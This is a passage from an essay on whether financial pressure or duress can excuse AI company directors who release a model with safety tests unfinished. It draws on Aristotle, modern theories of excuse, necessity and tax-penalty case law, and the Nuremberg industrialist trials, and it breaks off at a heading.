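The captain's case fits Nielsen's reading well. Aristotle says that "any sensible man" would jettison the cargo and does not suggest that he should be ashamed. Stocker can point to the people who are praised for enduring something base, since it is hard to see what they endure if the act is no longer base. The tyrant's case does not settle the question, because Aristotle never says what the shameful deed is. Di Nucci notes that Aristotle endorses the jettison but does not clearly endorse obeying the tyrant.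 Michael Pakaluk, whom Di Nucci quotes, suspects that Aristotle, with Socrates in mind, would have taken refusal seriously. Socrates refused an order from the Thirty Tyrants to arrest an innocent man, and later refused to escape from prison even for his family's sake. Di Nucci replies that most people would probably save their families, though it depends on the deed.

The dispute mostly affects what the example firm's directors can say after the release. If Stocker is right, they could say both that they were right to release the model and that they did something shameful, for which they owe the public an apology. If Nielsen is right, they have to choose between these claims. On either reading, anyone who calls the release right must show that it was the firm's best option. That depends on whether saving a company could ever be important enough to justify the risk to the public.

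### Profit does not compel

Aristotle also rejects the suggestion that pleasant and noble things compel people by attracting them from outside. If they did, every act would be compulsory, since everyone does everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble. He adds that acting under compulsion is painful, whereas people enjoy pursuing pleasant things. He also thinks the suggestion is self-serving, because those who make it take credit for their noble acts and blame the disgraceful ones on "pleasant things outside us". In the Standard Ebooks translation, he says we should instead blame "our own readiness to yield to their allurements".

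This rules out profit as an excuse. C. C. W. Taylor, whom Gillard quotes, thinks acts done for a monetary reward are not even plausible candidates for compulsion. But the money a company needs to survive usually also makes its owners richer, so it may be hard to tell whether they acted to save the company or to enrich themselves. One way to find out is to ask whether the directors would have accepted a smaller investment that kept the company open and let it finish the tests. If they turned down such an offer, they were pursuing a gain.

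The argument also applies to noble aims, which is a problem for companies that appeal to a mission, as OpenAI did when it sought more capital. On Aristotle's view, a good aim may be a reason to praise the decision, but it cannot have forced anyone to make it.

### The Eudemian version

In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle is readier to accept that a threat can compel. He considers people who do something bad to avoid flogging, prison or execution, and who say they were forced to. Perhaps they acted willingly, he says, since they could have endured the penalty. He then suggests that the answer depends on whether getting into the situation was up to the person. If it was, he acts willingly, even when he does something he does not wish to do. If it was not, he acts under compulsion in a sense, though not absolutely, because he chooses the purpose even if he does not choose the deed.

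The threatened harm must also be serious. Aristotle imagines someone who kills a man to avoid being caught as the man gropes for him, apparently in a game like blind man's buff. It would be "ridiculous" for the killer to plead necessity, because that plea requires that he would otherwise suffer a greater and more painful evil than the one he commits. A person is more compelled when avoiding violent pain than mild pain, and more when avoiding pain than when seeking enjoyment. What "rests with" a person is what that person's nature can bear.

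The two works overlap a good deal, but they excuse acts done under threat differently. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the man under threat acts more or less voluntarily, and we then ask whether to pardon him. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, someone who does evil to escape a greater evil may be acting unwillingly, so some of these acts are not voluntary at all. A company might therefore prefer the *Eudemian* account, but its conditions are no easier to meet. One condition is that the agent's situation did not depend on him, which is doubtful for the directors of the example firm, who set its budget and watched its cash run down.

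### The captain and the example firm

The captain is a poor comparison for the example firm, though a company in trouble would naturally like it. He sacrifices goods in his ship's care to save lives, whereas the firm endangers people outside the company to save itself. If the firm fails, its staff lose their jobs and its investors lose their money, but nobody dies. A closer parallel would be a captain who keeps his ship afloat by dumping barrels of burning pitch into a crowded harbour, where they might reach other boats. Aristotle's remark about what any sensible man would do does not cover that captain.

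Another difference, which Di Nucci credits to Pakaluk, is that the cargo would presumably have sunk with the ship anyway, so its owner loses nothing when the captain throws it overboard. But the public would have been safer if the firm had closed. Companies that point to their rivals, as Anthropic did, in effect deny this by claiming that much of the danger would arrive anyway. If they are right, their position is closer to the captain's. However, the captain can see the storm, while the company is relying on a forecast of what its competitors will do, and their models might do less harm than its own or harm different people.

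The comparison with the captain favours the firm in one respect, because its directors do not intend to hurt anyone. The captain intends to lose the cargo, because losing it is how he saves the crew. Di Nucci therefore concludes that the jettison falls outside the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits people to cause as a side effect a harm they may not cause on purpose. Any injury to the public from the release would be a side effect. But the traditional doctrine also requires a proportionately serious reason for allowing the harm, so the directors would still have to give one.

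The tyrant's victim resembles the directors in that another person sets the terms. But even if an investor who withholds money is making a threat, nobody's children die as a result. Scholars disagree about whether a man should do something shameful even to save his family from execution, so the case gives little support to people who endanger the public to save a business.

That leaves pardon, which Aristotle allows for acts done under pressure that no one could withstand. Insolvency is painful, but it does not meet that standard, since many directors have let a company fail without endangering anyone. A particular director might be at breaking point for other reasons, such as illness or a personal guarantee on the company's debts, and a fair judge might pardon that director but not the rest of the board. Even then, Phillips-Garrett's condition would require some evidence of a struggle, such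 as asking the investor for three more months or arguing against the release and losing. Reluctance would not be enough, since everyone who performs a mixed act is reluctant, including those Aristotle blames.

The directors might instead plead ignorance, Aristotle's other ground for pardon, because they had not finished the tests and did not know that the model was dangerous. But Aristotle says later in Book III that the law punishes people whose ignorance comes from negligence, because they could have taken the trouble to find out, as the directors could have by finishing the tests.

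## Why would pressure make someone less blameworthy?

Aristotle pardons people who give way to pressure that nobody could withstand, but he does not explain why the pressure should lessen the blame. Modern philosophers and lawyers have proposed four main explanations. The pressure may have overpowered the person's will. The person may have shown as much courage as anyone had a right to demand. The act may not show the disregard for others that it seems to. Or the person may have had no fair chance to avoid doing wrong. All four could excuse a terrified man who is forced at gunpoint to help with a robbery. They lead to different conclusions about somebody who gives way calmly after thinking it over, as company directors usually do.

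To compare the explanations, suppose the investor in the example firm stated its condition five weeks before the release. The directors met four times, read a memo from the staff running the safety tests, and voted to release the model with a third of the tests undone. They were worried and short of sleep, but nobody broke down. They now admit the release was wrong. The verdicts below are about the directors as people, because whether a company itself can be afraid is a separate question.

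### The overborne will

Many writers describe duress as fear that takes control of a person. Agule cites Brenda Baker and Joshua Dressler, who write of threats that overwhelm the will. Agule's example is someone who betrays a secret because the questioning is so abusive that he can no longer think clearly. If he could not have done otherwise, it seems unfair to blame him. This explanation also distinguishes excuses from justifications, because losing control does not make the act right.

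The standard objection is that a coerced person still chooses. *Excuse, justification and collapse* quotes the philosopher Hyman, who observes that people who yield to a threat often "could choose to resist", though at some danger to themselves. The paper also points out that it would be arbitrary to deny an excuse to a person whose family is in danger merely because special training keeps that person calm. An overwhelming urge doesn't always excuse an action, either. Perhaps most people would steal if they had a ring that made them invisible, but we would still blame them.

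Kant suggested a test of whether a desire is really irresistible. We ask a man who says he cannot control his lust whether he would control it if he would be hanged afterwards on a gallows outside the house. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, quote the passage but think the test is too strict. They mention an agoraphobe who will not leave home even for his daughter's wedding, though he would leave if the house were on fire. He could resist his fear in that extreme case, but he still deserves an excuse for missing the wedding.

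Most of the directors would presumably have refused the investor if each had faced a month in prison for releasing the model early, which is a much milder threat than the gallows. They weighed one consequence against another in the ordinary way, so the pressure did not overpower their will.

### The courage that others may demand

In *The Gist of Excuses*, Gardner rejects the idea that an excuse shows incapacity. He argues that a person with an excuse "lived up to our expectations", meaning what we may properly demand of people, which can differ from what they usually do. So nobody can be excused by pleading that they have always been a coward. The Model Penal Code's "person of reasonable firmness" sets a similar standard. Someone can meet it without panicking, so the trained person who stays calm can still be excused. Gardner notes elsewhere that people who plead fear or anger claim that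 the emotion was itself reasonable.

The standard varies with a person's role. Gardner imagines a young soldier at a checkpoint who has been warned of a terrorist attack and shoots a motorist as she reaches for her car documents. Gardner argues that the soldier should have been as capable of keeping a level head as a soldier in a troubled frontier zone ought to be, even if he was too inexperienced to manage it. Coping with threats is part of a soldier's job. We may expect less of him than of his sergeant, but only because a junior soldier has a different role.

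Handling demanding investors and cash shortages is likewise part of a director's job. A person who cannot refuse an investor is unfit to run a company whose product might hurt people, even if they are inexperienced. An engineer who carried out the release on the board's instructions might meet the lower standard for engineers, but the directors do not meet the standard for directors unless letting a company close is too much to ask of any director.

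Holding people to a standard they cannot reach may seem harsh. H. L. A. Hart defended excuses for people who lack the capacity to obey the law, because everyone should be able to avoid punishment. Gardner answers that this is a good reason to define offences so that everyone can avoid committing them, but that excuses are not meant to guide anyone's conduct. Someone who gives in to pressure partly because they expect to be excused loses the excuse. A board would lose it, for example, if it discussed how "we had no choice" would sound to the public and then voted for the release partly because it would sound good.

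Gardner's explanation has a deeper problem. If the directors had shown all the courage anyone could fairly demand, it would be hard to say what they did wrong. *Excuse, justification and collapse* opens with a mobster who threatens to slash a witness's face unless the witness lies in court. We could call the perjury wrong but excusable, or we could say that lying under such a threat is permissible, in which case the excuse becomes a justification.

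The paper's solution uses two standards. Whether an act is wrong depends on how an impartial and reasonably brave person would weigh the reasons for and against it. How much blame the agent deserves depends on how much weight it would be "fair and humane" to expect this agent to give those reasons, after allowing for weaknesses that deserve sympathy. Favouring one's own child is such a weakness, and we may not even want people to lose it. Favouring one's own company over the safety of strangers is much less appealing. The author admits that the two standards do not settle every moral case, because deciding which standard a given pressure affects may require a theory of right and wrong.

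### What the act shows about the person

P. F. Strawson connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the goodwill or ill will people show us. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I have no reason to resent them. On this view, pressure excuses people when it shows they were not indifferent to those they harmed.

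R. Jay Wallace develops the idea by arguing that moral obligations apply to choices rather than to bodily movements. A person under duress chooses to do something bad rather than suffer something else, which is different from simply choosing to do it and may break no obligation. The directors could say that they made this kind of choice, to endanger the public rather than lose the firm.

In *The Power of Excuses*, Sliwa objects that Wallace's account again turns the excuse into a justification. If a villain threatens to kill my child unless I praise his hideous sweater, lying about the sweater is permissible, so I need no excuse. A harder case is a witness who gives in to police intimidation and helps convict an innocent person. Her choice was wrong even when we describe it fully, but the intimidation may still excuse her. Wallace's account doesn't allow for that kind of excuse.

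On Sliwa's own proposal, when someone does wrong, we infer that they had no morally adequate intention at that moment. An excuse blocks the inference by giving another explanation for the act, such as a slip, a reasonable mistake or a loss of self-control. The witness may have meant to tell the truth throughout but lost the ability to do so. Weakness of will is no excuse, because a weak-willed person abandons the good intention. Sliwa borrows an example from Austin, who helps himself to two portions of ice cream at a college dinner without snatching or gobbling. Austin observed that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

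By this standard the directors were weak-willed, because they had intended to finish the tests and then changed the plan. Sliwa gives an example that helps to tell the two conditions apart. A man who puts on gloves before picking up a hammer, so that he leaves no fingerprints, has not lost control. The directors presumably had a lawyer read the launch announcement, which would be a similar sign of control. Sliwa accepts the uncomfortable consequence that someone who coolly calculates the risks and steals a wallet to protect a threatened child has no excuse, though the theft may well be justified.

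Sliwa leaves the directors another possible excuse, because stress can impair reasoning as well as self-control. An overworked emergency doctor trying to do her best for a stroke patient may give slightly too much weight to survival and too little to quality of life. She chooses the wrong treatment, but her intention is mostly sound. Directors who honestly tried to weigh the danger to the public and got it slightly wrong would be in a similar position. But Sliwa, like Aristotle, does not excuse negligent ignorance, and the directors had cut the tests short.

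People who stay calm under pressure are easier to excuse on Gideon Rosen's account of duress, which Agule summarises. Rosen thinks we require basic decency of one another rather than a perfect commitment to morality. Somebody with acceptable concern for others will therefore sometimes do wrong when doing right would require a great sacrifice. Decent people might have released the model to save their colleagues' jobs if the untested part could at worst have caused minor inconvenience. It is much harder to believe they would have released it if that part could have killed people.

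### A fair chance to avoid wrongdoing

Hart wrote that the people we punish should have had normal capacities for obeying the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". Brink and Nelkin build a general theory of responsibility on this idea. A responsible person must be able to recognise what is right and act on it, and their situation must give them a fair chance to do so. A man who drives a getaway car because robbers have threatened his family may reason well, but the threat leaves him without a fair chance to stay out of the robbery.

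This explanation suits a company better than the legal rules on duress do, because Brink and Nelkin think a hard choice imposed by natural forces can excuse someone in the same way as a threat. The directors would therefore not have to prove that the investor coerced them. Brink and Nelkin also suggest that a person's capacities and situation may interact. Adolescents find it harder than adults to resist their friends, so the same peer pressure might excuse a teenager but not an adult. Similarly, less pressure might be enough to excuse a director who was ill or exhausted.

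But a fair chance to do right must mean more than an easy one. If having to make a large sacrifice makes the chance unfair, one may ask why it doesn't also make the wrong act permissible. The first version of reasonable firmness had the same problem. Brink and Nelkin answer, much as Rich does, that giving in to pressure is justified only when it is the lesser evil. When it is the greater evil, it may still be excusable if the pressure was more than a person "could or should be expected to resist". Because the test includes "should", applying it still requires deciding who ought to bear the loss.

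In the example firm, it seems fair for the directors and investors to bear it. They accepted the chance of failure in return for the chance of a large profit, and the public did not. The directors also had a fair opportunity to refuse at any of the four meetings, although refusing would have been expensive.

Husak (2025) argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that Brink's theory cannot explain why it matters if someone doesn't know they are doing wrong. This objection applies to real AI companies because they have mostly said that their choices were right. If they sincerely believe this but are mistaken, ignorance would be a more natural excuse for them than pressure.

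### Kant on acts that nobody can deter

All four explanations are about blame, but there can be reasons not to punish someone who fully deserves blame. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant discusses a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another man off a plank. Kant argues that no criminal law could deter him, because he faces drowning now and the law can only threaten him with death later, after a trial that may never take place. Kant concludes that the act is unpunishable but not blameless, and he criticises lawyers who confuse the two.

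A company near insolvency resembles the man in the sea in one respect, because a fine payable next year will not deter it if it expects to be bankrupt by then. But the law can still threaten its directors with prison or a ban on running companies. Even if no penalty could have deterred them, Kant's argument would only spare them punishment, and would not show that they were blameless.

### Sudden and sustained pressure

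Financial pressure can last for months, whereas the usual examples of duress last for minutes. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, see this as a reason ordinary duress fits companies badly. Duress is a response to immediate circumstances, while the market creates "a general insecurity of the firm's position". They look instead to Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a government for an excuse that might cover firms.

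The directors' plea weakens over time under all four explanations. Panic rarely lasts through four board meetings, and a director who falters when the investor first calls has weeks to recover their nerve and can refuse at each meeting. Repetition also makes it harder to argue that an act does not reflect on the person. Gardner remarks that one cowardly action does not make someone a coward, but that cowardice consists of such actions added together. A board that puts off the tests month after month begins to look as if it does not care about the results.

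Still, acting quickly does not by itself excuse someone. Agule compares two parents. Abra deliberates for several weeks before submitting false papers to move her children ahead of other families in a visa queue. Absalom, a former boxer, sees a teenager threatening his son and immediately punches the teenager several times, when opening the door would have been enough. Agule denies both parents an ordinary excuse because their faculties were working normally. He instead proposes a separate defence, which is that good parents are especially alert to their own children's interests, and this valuable trait will predictably lead them to overlook other people's interests now and then.

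Directors might try to use this defence, since concern for staff is a good quality in an employer. But a good director of a company with a dangerous product would be just as alert to the people the product could hurt, so directors who overlooked those people were doing the job badly.

The best reply on the directors' behalf is that prolonged pressure wears people down, as Sliwa accepts. People lose self-control in an instant, but it usually weakens first. A parent who has been up for several nights with a teething baby needs more effort to stay patient than a rested one, and may eventually be unable to make that effort. Psychologists disagree about how self-control weakens, and a recent review that Sliwa cites found the evidence inconclusive. Even so, most people will recognise the experience. Six months of worry about payroll could leave a director less able to resist the pressure than on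 the first day.

This reply explains suddenly giving in to pressure better than it explains a plan with a launch date. It also gives people who know their self-control is weakening a reason to take precautions. A board could hand the decision to someone who is rested, or agree early on not to release the model until the head of testing approves it. Sliwa does not excuse people who lose their self-control because they neglected to protect it.

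Pressure that lasts for months can still excuse careful, repeated wrongdoing. Suppose kidnappers hold a vehicle inspector's daughter for half a year and make him pass unsafe lorries every week. He plans each false certificate in advance, but few people would blame him much more for the twentieth than for the first, because the threat is constant and he has no safe way to end it. The length of the pressure therefore counts against the directors less than what they could have done with the time.

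### Full and partial excuse

An excuse can remove all the blame for a wrong or, if it is only partial, reduce it. Similarly, English law reduces murder to manslaughter when abnormal mental functioning substantially impaired the killer's judgment or self-control. *Excuse, justification and collapse* applies the idea to duress with the case of Janice, who steals expensive equipment from the hospital where she works because a mobster has threatened to beat up her son. If the theft does much more harm than the beating would, it is wrong, but one may still think that her fear for her son removes some or all of her blame.

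A partial excuse is narrower than mitigation. It lowers the person's responsibility for the act, so it must rest on something that affected them when they acted. Directors who apologise at once and compensate the victims may earn a lighter penalty, but they were no less responsible when they voted. In Sliwa's example, a person who drops a mug because their hand is soapy has a full excuse, but may still owe a replacement as well as an apology.

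The most plausible partial excuse for the example firm's directors is that months of strain had weakened their judgment. This excuse would be stronger for a director who argued against the release at three meetings and gave way at the fourth than for one who supported it from the start. The remaining blame would also depend on how serious the wrong was. David Brink measures blame by multiplying the wrongness of an act by the person's responsibility for it. Suppose the release was a wrong of 100 on some scale and strain reduced a director's responsibility to 70%. The director's blame is then 70, while someone who breaks a minor promise, a wrong of 5, with no excuse has a blame of 5. A director with a good partial excuse for exposing thousands of people to serious danger can therefore deserve far more blame than someone with no excuse for an ordinary wrong.

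## Do courts accept economic hardship as a defence?

Courts hardly ever treat a lack of money as a defence to a crime, though months of worry about money may slightly reduce a director's blame. Under American common law, a threat of economic hardship is not serious enough to count as duress. Contract law lets people undo some agreements they made under illegitimate financial pressure ("economic duress"), but this is not a defence to a crime. Poor people who stole or trespassed have usually pleaded necessity rather than duress, mostly without success.

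Judges have made exceptions for people in danger from hunger or cold. Tax law also excuses some firms that pay their taxes late because they ran out of money, which is the closest thing to a financial excuse for a company.

### Why judges refuse

In *State v. Moe* (1933), the Washington Supreme Court rejected economic hardship as a criminal defence. In September 1932, during the Great Depression, a crowd of unemployed people in Anacortes, Washington, had marched to the Red Cross to demand a larger flour allowance. When the chairman of the relief committee refused, dozens of them took food from a grocery shop without paying. The trial judge refused to hear evidence of poverty in the area, and a jury convicted four men of grand larceny and riot. The Supreme Court cleared one man who had only stood by, but upheld the other convictions. It wrote that hardship could reduce a sentence, but that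 economic necessity "has never been accepted as a defense to a criminal charge", because accepting it would let individuals take the law into their own hands.

The English Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in a civil case, *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971). The council wanted to evict people in desperate need of housing who had moved into its empty houses. Lord Denning accepted that people may sacrifice property to save lives in an emergency. He cited an old case in which a ferry passenger, much like Aristotle's captain, threw another man's casket overboard in a storm. But he feared that if homelessness excused trespass, "necessity would open a door no man could shut", because people who were not in extreme need would imagine or invent one. Lord Justice Edmund Davies warned that necessity could become "simply a mask for anarchy".

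The court had two further reasons. Denning thought the squatters should look for help elsewhere, from the council, the minister or "the charitable and good", and the court regarded the use of empty council houses as a political decision. Schwartz (2008), in *Is There a Common Law Necessity Defense in Federal Criminal Law?*, explains that a necessity defence helps in situations that legislators failed to foresee, but troubles judges because it requires each court to decide which of two evils was worse. Schwartz quotes a federal appeals court's admission that the defence allows judges "to act as individual legislatures".

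The argument that the defendants could have found help elsewhere was weak in both cases. The relief committee had just turned the marchers down, and Denning referred the squatters to the same council that was evicting them. The argument is stronger against a company, which can ask a bankruptcy court to hold off its creditors while it reorganises or closes.

Denning's fear of invented needs also applies more strongly to companies. Almost any company could use more money, and it can create a shortage by spending what it has. An investor could even create the excuse by writing a condition into a funding agreement. If such a condition excused the example firm, investors who wanted earlier releases would have a good reason to include one.

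Still, these reasons mostly concern what would happen if courts recognised the defence, and they don't show that the defendants deserved blame. Denning said the court could sympathise with the squatters. A starving thief may be blameless even if a judge has good reason to convict, so a company could lose in court and still claim a moral excuse.

The court also objected that the squatters' peril was "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs" rather than an emergency, and this objection is harder for a company to answer. It seems harsh on people without homes, since a long spell of homelessness is worse than a short one and they may have had no way to end it. But a company with six months of cash can use that time to look for other money or cut its costs.

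### Hunger and cold

In 2014 police in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, repeatedly found a homeless man, David Magadini, lying beside heaters in buildings whose owners had banned him. A jury convicted him of seven trespasses. In *Commonwealth vs. David Magadini* (2016), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ordered a new trial on six of the charges because the jury should have considered the defence of necessity. A new jury would have to weigh his plight against the intrusion on the owners and occupiers.

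As in Canada, a defendant in Massachusetts needs some evidence of imminent danger and of having no legal alternative. The trial judge thought Magadini could have gone to a motel or the police station, but the higher court disagreed. The only local shelter had told him to leave in 2007, and he had been trying to rent an apartment for about seven years. He had to rule out only the alternatives that a reasonable person in his situation would probably have considered. The court also declined to say that he had to leave his home town for a shelter twenty miles away.

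Magadini's case depended on the cold more than on his lack of money. He sometimes had cash for rent, and one building manager testified that Magadini had burst in "flashing money in hand" and demanded an apartment. The court upheld his seventh conviction, for using an ice cream shop's toilet in June, because there was no evidence that he was in danger that day.

Italy's highest court decided a similar case about hunger in the same year, according to Codacons' *Food theft is no crime for the hungry, Italian court rules* (2016). Roman Ostriakov, a homeless man, paid for breadsticks at a supermarket but hid sausage and cheese. The lower courts sentenced him to six months in prison and a €100 fine, but the Court of Cassation held that he had committed no crime. Blitz Quotidiano's *Se hai fame puoi rubare è quasi legge lo dice la Cassazione* quotes the judges as reasoning that he took a little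 food to meet an immediate and essential need to eat.

The defence requires a present danger of serious harm to the person, and the same court has refused it to people who were poor but not in immediate danger. One was a homeless woman who stole €82 worth of parmesan to resell, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Cassazione, rubare sempre reato anche se per fame, c'è la Caritas*. She might have spent the money on food, so it seems to matter how directly the theft meets the need. Another woman, who said she was jobless and evicted and had a pregnant daughter to support, had connected herself to the electricity grid without paying. The judges said that electricity provides comforts and opportunities but that going without it does not threaten a person's existence, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Cassazione, l'energia elettrica non è indispensabile alla vita*.

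A company cannot go hungry or cold, though its failure may eventually leave some employees struggling to buy food. The Italian ruling might then excuse an employee who stole a meal, but it does not support an employer who endangers strangers to keep paying wages.

The Massachusetts judges also required people to look harder for alternatives when their conduct could do more harm. They were lenient with Magadini because nothing suggested that he might physically hurt anyone. They contrasted him with Kendall, who drove drunk to get his girlfriend to hospital after she suffered a serious head wound. Kendall's defence failed because he had not first asked anyone for help, although a neighbour was at home about forty feet away. A company that endangers the public is more like Kendall, who put other people on the road at risk, than Magadini. Saving a business is also a weaker reason than Kendall's,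 which was to protect someone from bodily harm.

One part of the Massachusetts ruling would help the example firm. The court considered only the alternatives Magadini had when he was in danger, and did not hold it against him that he might have found shelter before the cold came. The directors would likewise want a judge to consider only the options they had in their last week of cash, but the Canadian rule on foreseeable peril would not allow that.

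### Laws that expect some firms to close

Companies more often plead hardship against a regulation than against a charge of theft. Union Electric, which supplied power in Missouri, challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) approval of the state's clean-air plan, arguing that economic and technical difficulties had made the plan's emission limits impossible to meet. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), finding that Congress had meant such difficulties to be "wholly foreign" to the agency's review of a state plan. The Senate committee behind the federal law had written that existing polluters should either meet the standard or close. Missouri could consider costs when it wrote the plan or granted exemptions, but the EPA could not reject the plan just because it might close a power station.

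American workplace-safety law requires standards for toxic substances to be feasible, and feasibility includes cost. But in 1974 a federal appeals court reviewing a limit on asbestos dust said that a standard could be feasible even if it put some employers out of business. The court thought this could be consistent with the law's purpose when an employer had lagged behind the rest of the industry in protecting its workers.

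Both rulings concern whether a rule is valid, not whether to excuse a company that breaks it. But they make necessity harder to plead, because that defence is meant for situations legislators did not foresee. If legislators knew that a safety rule would close some firms and passed it anyway, a firm facing closure can't claim that they overlooked its situation. This argument is weaker for a new technology whose dangers legislators have not yet considered.

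### Late taxes

American employers deduct income and social security taxes from wages and hold the money in trust for the government. An employer that pays it over late owes a penalty unless it had "reasonable cause" and was not guilty of "willful neglect". Under the Treasury's regulations, a firm has reasonable cause if, despite taking ordinary business care, it could not pay on time or would have suffered undue hardship by doing so. Undue hardship means a substantial financial loss, not just inconvenience.

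Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a shortage of money can ever meet this test. The Sixth Circuit took the strictest view in *Brewery, Inc. v. United States of America* (1994), a case about the Bogey Inn, an Ohio restaurant. Its remodelling cost $900,000 instead of $600,000, and a neighbour's bankruptcy left it with unexpected sewage bills. It then lost about half of its projected business because of work on a nearby bridge. For two and a half years it deducted taxes from its employees' wages but used the money to pay other creditors. The judges held that financial difficulties could never excuse this, repeating an earlier ruling that a company may not make the government "an unwilling partner in a floundering business". They also noted that the owners had not asked for more time or offered to pay in instalments.

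Five years later, the Third Circuit's *East Wind Industries, Inc. v. United States of America* (1999) rejected that absolute rule and excused a military clothing manufacturer. Corrupt defence officials had demanded bribes from the company. When it stopped cooperating, they withheld payments and rejected good stock, which cost the company more than $5.1 million. It left its suppliers and rent unpaid and laid off many workers. Its vice-president, Mario D'Antonio, mortgaged his house to keep it going and worked undercover for the FBI. The company eventually recovered $2.1 million from the defence agencies and paid its overdue taxes in full.

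The Third Circuit adopted the Second Circuit's approach in *Fran Corp. v. United States of America* (1999), which requires judges to weigh all the facts of a firm's finances. This seems the better reading, because the regulations expressly require it. The case was a "close question" because East Wind had granted the officials favours in earlier years and D'Antonio had pleaded guilty to two offences. But the majority thought the company could not have foreseen that small favours would lead to its ruin, and described the government as an "active participant" in the company's collapse.

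Judge Stapleton, dissenting in *East Wind Industries, Inc. v. United States*, thought that if officials had wronged the company, it should recover its losses from them, perhaps including the tax penalties. He treated whether the company had reasonable cause for paying late as a separate question. The same distinction applies to a company that blames its investor. Even if the investor treated it badly, that would not by itself excuse what the company did to other people.

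Even courts that reject the absolute rule rarely accept hardship as an excuse. When the Fifth Circuit decided *Staff IT, Inc. v. United States of America* in 2007, the judges knew of only one appeal that a taxpayer had won on this ground, *East Wind*. Staff IT, a Houston staffing agency, had lost major clients and its main lender, and one of its owners had borrowed $300,000 against his home to support it. But for months the firm paid nearly everyone else, including its three owners, before it paid the government. Each owner received $240,000 a year. The judges refused to second-guess the firm's spending on marketing and entertainment, but ruled against it because it had knowingly put its payroll taxes last. A few firms have won since. Landy and Doerring's *United States Tax Court Agrees with Taxpayer and Finds Reasonable Cause* describes a 2011 case in which the Tax Court excused a stair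 company that had laid off staff after a hurricane and the 2008 economic collapse.

In British law, a shortage of funds is never in itself an excuse for paying tax late, but the cause of the shortage may be. The leading case concerned John Steptoe, an electrical contractor who did 95% of his work for a London council that persistently took six to eight weeks to pay. All three judges accepted that the cause of a shortage could be an excuse, and two of them excused Steptoe (Tan, 1992, *Law Report*). Lord Justice Scott dissented because he thought a business should arrange its finances to cope with the normal hazards of its trade, such as customers who pay late.

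In *ETB 2014 v HMRC* (2016), the Upper Tribunal described the majority's test as whether the shortage of money was "reasonably avoidable" through foresight and diligence. The excuse lasts only until the taxpayer could reasonably have found other money. Parliament has written an exception into the rules on late payment, so a shortage can be an excuse if events outside the taxpayer's control caused it. The taxpayer must pay without unreasonable delay once the excuse ends.

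This exception helped a company called ESC, according to Buzzacott's *Late tax payment penalties*. The tax authority took more than six months to process ESC's claim for a £478,893 repayment, and meanwhile charged it a £9,025 penalty for paying a smaller bill late. But Taxation's *Insufficiency of funds does not excuse late payment* (2025) reports that a landlord who had already defaulted nine times lost a case under the older rules, although his tenants had stopped paying rent during the Covid-19 pandemic.

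Steptoe, East Wind and ESC were all short of money because someone was late paying them what they were owed, but the example firm's investor owes it nothing until the firm meets the condition. Scott would regard an investor who sets terms as a normal hazard of running a start-up. The majority in *Steptoe* would ask whether careful directors could have avoided depending on that investor, so these directors could at least explain what they had tried.

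Even if they passed that test, the tax cases would support only a narrow excuse. A firm that succeeds with this defence avoids the penalty but still owes the tax, which the government can collect with interest, whereas people injured by an unsafe model may never recover. American judges are also strictest about withheld taxes because the employer is spending money that it holds for someone else. The example firm similarly risks other people's safety, without their consent, to stay in business.

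## What happened when companies said they had no choice?

The tax cases were about late payments, but businesspeople have also pleaded that they had no choice when charged with much more serious offences, such as using slave labour or paying armed groups. These cases are the closest tests of the plea an AI company might make, and in most of them somebody really was threatening violence.

In 1947 and 1948, American military tribunals in Nuremberg tried the leaders of three German industrial groups: the steel and coal producer Flick, the chemical company IG Farben, and the steel and arms maker Krupp. All three had used forced labourers during the Second World War. The directors pleaded necessity, saying they had feared punishment by the Nazi government. Most lawyers would now call this defence duress. The tribunals accepted it for four of the six defendants in *Flick* and most of those in *IG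 Farben*, but rejected it in *Krupp*.

The tribunals tried the directors, not the companies, so the three judgments do not show whether a company itself can be excused. The Farben judges noted that the company was not on trial and could not receive a criminal penalty.

### Flick and the extra freight cars

The Mazal Library's *Slave Labor* records that all six defendants in *Flick* faced the slave-labour charge. The judges found that the government set production quotas, punished firms that missed them and controlled the supply of workers. When a firm reported a shortage to the labour office, the office sent whomever it had, and no plant manager could effectively object. The army ran the prisoner-of-war camps and the SS ran those for concentration-camp inmates, and managers could visit only with their permission. The secret police were ready to punish anyone who seemed to obstruct the system.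 On these facts the tribunal accepted the defence for Steinbrinck, Burkart, Kaletsch and Terberger, who it thought had not wanted to use such workers.

The judges convicted the other two defendants, Friedrich Flick and his colleague Weiss. With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss had asked for a larger production quota of railway freight cars than the government required of the firm, and then helped obtain a large number of Russian prisoners of war to build them. The judges wrote that these steps were "initiated not in governmental circles but in the plant management", a passage the Nuernberg Military Tribunal quoted in *Krupp*. The two men had acted to keep the plant near full capacity rather than out of fear.

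Weiss and Flick lived under the same dictatorship as the four men who were acquitted, and the judges acknowledged that the war effort required every firm to produce as much as it could. But this general pressure did not excuse a step that nobody had ordered. Competition between AI companies is more like the general demand for war production than like an order. It gives every developer a reason to hurry, but it does not require any of them to release a particular model in a particular week.

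The defence in *Flick* also argued that refusing would have been useless. Prosecutors summarised the argument in a speech printed in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal: the workers would still have been enslaved and somebody else would have filled the orders, so refusing would have been "a futile martyrdom". The prosecutors replied that the question was academic, because nothing in the evidence suggested that Flick would have preferred idle plants to slave labour even if the state had promised not to harm him. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone has a similar form to the defence's, though it concerns a risk and not an atrocity.

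Their reply shows that the futility of refusing was not Flick's reason, though it does not show that a refusal would have achieved anything. His reason matters more for an excuse than for a justification. If stopping would do no good, that may help to justify a company's decision to continue, whatever its directors were thinking. But directors who want to be excused because they were forced need some evidence that they would have stopped if they safely could, such as an early plan to finish the tests or a record of asking rivals to slow down together.

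### IG Farben and the factory at Auschwitz

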